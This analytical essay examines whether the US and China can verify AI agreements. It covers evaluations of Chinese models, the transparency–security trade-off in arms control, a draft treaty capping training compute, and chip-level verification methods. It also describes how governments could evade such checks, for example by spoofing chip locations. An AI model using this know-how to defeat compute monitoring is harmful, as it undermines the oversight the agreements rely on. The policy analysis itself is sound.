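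AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of the open models, so its results may slightly understate their skill. Its test networks have no defenders, and AISI treats the results from them as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about anything but hacking, so its figures cannot be used to judge the risk from biology.

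American government tests support this. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about six months earlier. CAISI also put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the same model matched an American one only five months older.

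Bloomberg Intelligence reported a much smaller gap in October. The best Chinese model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of puzzles and questions, and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, a difference of 3 per cent. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the difference had been 15 per cent earlier in the year. Models with similar scores on a general test can still differ widely in a dangerous skill. In the July tests of Kimi K3, CAISI and AISI also asked models to turn 41 known flaws in web browser software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. CAISI calls these results preliminary.

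Outside testers have found released Chinese models behind American ones, mostly by four to nine months. The disagreement among these estimates hardly matters for judging which country is ahead, but it matters much more to a government deciding how long it can risk slowing down.

Washington therefore already has something close to the example's disclosure regime for published Chinese models, without Beijing's help. All these estimates miss unreleased models and military systems. They may also understate the American lead, since export controls have at times kept leading American models off the market.

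Beijing loses more than Washington when capabilities are not disclosed. When CAISI and AISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Chinese testers can use only the public versions, which refuse many of the requests used in such tests.

### How disclosure can do harm

Coe and Vaynman formalize a serious argument for China's reluctance to disclose. In their model, one state may secretly build weapons while another tries to detect this. The first state can stay closed, leaving the second to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to monitoring. An agreement must then pass two tests.

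The first is the transparency requirement, which ensures that cheating does not pay. Coe and Vaynman's condition, slightly simplified in its notation, is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects cheating in a given period, and λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in that period. S is the two states' combined gain from an agreement. G is how much better off a cheating state would be with the new weapons than if the other state had caught and punished it, and k is the cost of the secret effort. δ, which is less than 1, makes future gains count for less than present ones.

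Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the most a cheat could lose, weighted by the chance of detection, and on what it could expect to gain. Better detection raises the expected loss. When cheating works faster or brings larger benefits, the expected gain rises by more than the expected loss in the cases where detection matters, so the agreement needs closer monitoring.

The second test, the security requirement, is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep to the agreement. Monitoring therefore has a minimum, below which the watched state would cheat, and a maximum, above which the watching state would take advantage. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off.

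Iraq is their clearest case. They argue that it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. As a result, the inspections never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared they would reveal how weak its forces were. China's likely worry about computing power is closer to Britain's.

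An inspector who counts chips in a Chinese data centre also learns where the building is, which would help an attacker in a war. The inspector might also learn which supplier got round American export controls. Coe and Vaynman expect this trade-off between transparency and security to be worse in states that keep more secrets, and at military sites where inspectors might see other things. By this reasoning, China, as the more secretive state, would lose more than the United States from the same inspection, even if its AI were just as good.

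The history of arms control also offers some support for agreements without disclosure. Naval limits were the most successful arms control between the world wars because governments could check on large warships through espionage. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. An agreement can therefore work with a closed rival, provided outsiders can see the thing it limits. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and don't look like anything civilian. AI training is also hard for outsiders to observe and to distinguish from civilian activity, while a published model is easier to observe.

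Evidence from three historical settings cannot prove that the trade-off will defeat an agreement on AI, but AI seems to worsen the trade-off in at least one way. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the dilemma that states want to restrain military competition over technology that also has civilian uses, without giving up the civilian benefits. The chips that train a hacking tool can also train a medical assistant, so inspectors would have to look inside civilian companies to tell the two apart.

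In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then tend to sign lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception sometimes take a calculated risk on intensive verification. Washington and Beijing arguably belong to the second group, which would make their choice of lightly monitored measures so far a little surprising.

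### Designs that demand disclosure

Some researchers accept these dangers because they think the alternative is worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Californian non-profit MIRI, sets out the most demanding proposal. Its draft treaty would halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability until someone can build it safely. A US–Chinese Executive Council would run the treaty.

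- The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Governments would find existing chips through supply records, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and would track new chips from the factory.
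- Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, until tamper-resistant devices could take over some of the work.
- The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, which governments would check partly through interviews.

Under the treaty, China would have to reveal almost everything it now protects. Chinese companies would also have to stop making models as large as DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. American companies would give up more, and Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would cede the American lead and might leak sensitive information. They also say that the political will does not yet exist, so they propose building up to the treaty in stages, which makes it a long-term goal more than an opening offer.

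Disclosing in stages helps with the political problem more than with the trade-off. Early stages could cover information that reveals little, such as lists of civilian test laboratories. But China would eventually have to say how many chips it has, and the objection would then apply in full.

Baker and colleagues examine how anyone could verify rules on large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of chips for months. They draw on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and take no position on which rules governments should adopt. They divide verification into checking whether a country used its declared computing as it claimed and whether it has any computing it failed to declare.

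They describe six ways to answer these questions, each of which could in principle work alone:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The three methods that rely on people could start soonest because they need no new technology. Their weakness is that a government could share the secret with only a few loyal employees. A Chinese engineer who spoke out would face severe risks, although Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state.

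Some demands for disclosure come from China. Around the start of September 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers read as setting conditions for the talks that month. According to the Center for American Progress, the post argued that Washington should investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to restrict models and disclose risks. The think tank also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

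One post is weak evidence, and asking the stronger side to go first fits the white paper's approach to disarmament. Joint testing would be different, because it would show each side something about what the other's models can do. American officials could find out fairly easily whether Beijing is serious about joint testing by proposing a test of one old model from each country.

### Could a check confirm a limit and reveal nothing else?

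Engineers hope to reduce the trade-off with devices that check a single fact and keep everything else secret. For a limit on training, the most developed idea is compute accounting. A data centre's operator records the work its chips have done. The other side picks parts of that work, and a small computer that both governments trust reruns them to check whether the results match. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

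Suppose, again with invented figures, that a data centre has 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second. In 30 days the chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A run of 10^24 operations needs about 278,000 chip-hours, or just under 4 per cent of the total. If inspectors can confirm 98 per cent of the month's work, the unexplained 2 per cent is too little for a forbidden run. After two months, the unexplained hours slightly exceed what the run needs. If several data centres can work together, inspectors also have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them.

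This method could hide what a company trained, on what data and with what code, but it could not easily hide how many chips the company has. The total number of chips is part of the calculation, and a limit means little unless the inspectors know that no chips are missing from the record. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality mainly as protecting models, data and code from theft. That would reassure OpenAI or Anthropic, but it does much less for Beijing, which has more reason to hide its computing power than its code.

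A chip that reports its location comes closest to a remedy. It would exchange signals with servers around the world, which would estimate its position from its response time. Scher and Thiergart note that this might reveal only the general area, so a government would not have to show inspectors the building. But the other side would still learn how many chips responded, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

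A simpler restriction, which would not require inspectors to see any code, is to limit how fast data moves in and out of each group of, for example, 128 chips. The chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, but it would be hard to link thousands of them to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

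A test inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a chip, could keep more secret than compute accounting, because it would output only whether the model's hacking score was above or below an agreed line. The rival would learn very little else from a result below the line, and a result above it is the one fact the agreement exists to reveal. The test would still need some way to confirm that the company submitted its best model, which again means counting chips or trusting a declaration.

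Few of these methods are ready. Some chips already have suitable security features, but Baker and colleagues expect determined governments to get round the checks based on chips and attached devices until research makes substantial progress. Their paper is a working draft that had not been formally peer reviewed. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart also thought most methods needed years of development. They guessed that engineers could design and test one device, a tamper-proof processor that sits beside an existing chip and checks its work, in under two years.

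Distrust of the chips' manufacturers is a further problem, and better engineering may not solve it. China would be reluctant to trust monitoring features in an Nvidia chip, and Americans would distrust the same features in a Huawei chip. Add-on devices that both sides inspect before installation would avoid some of this distrust, so they may be a better choice than new chips.

Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without restraints could do harm by concentrating information and power, or by letting one government shut down another's computers. They suggest limiting verification to very large uses of AI and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

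### Which goals survive

Some goals can be met with little knowledge of how capable the other side's AI is. Notifying each other of incidents can still lower the risk of mistaking an accident for an attack, and either government benefits from sealing its own test networks or keeping AI from terrorists.

Washington can also learn what Chinese models can do when companies publish them. Some experts thought Xi hinted in a July 2026 speech that Beijing might restrict publication. If it did, the United States would lose much of this information and would need disclosure more than it does now.

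Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. During that time, American companies could slow down without knowing what was happening in Chinese laboratories, though a cautious government would allow a shorter pause if it were unsure how large the lead was. A longer slowdown would require both countries to hold back, and each would have to know that the other was doing so. Promises and tests of published models could not establish this, because a government could comply in public while training a larger model in secret.

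Numerical limits on training or on dangerous skills also fail when capabilities are not disclosed. So does early warning about unreleased models, unless a company or government chooses to give it. Military AI is the hardest case, because the designs that come closest to solving this problem rely on access to data centres, which armed forces would be the least likely to grant. The pledge on human control over nuclear weapons does not provide for such access either.
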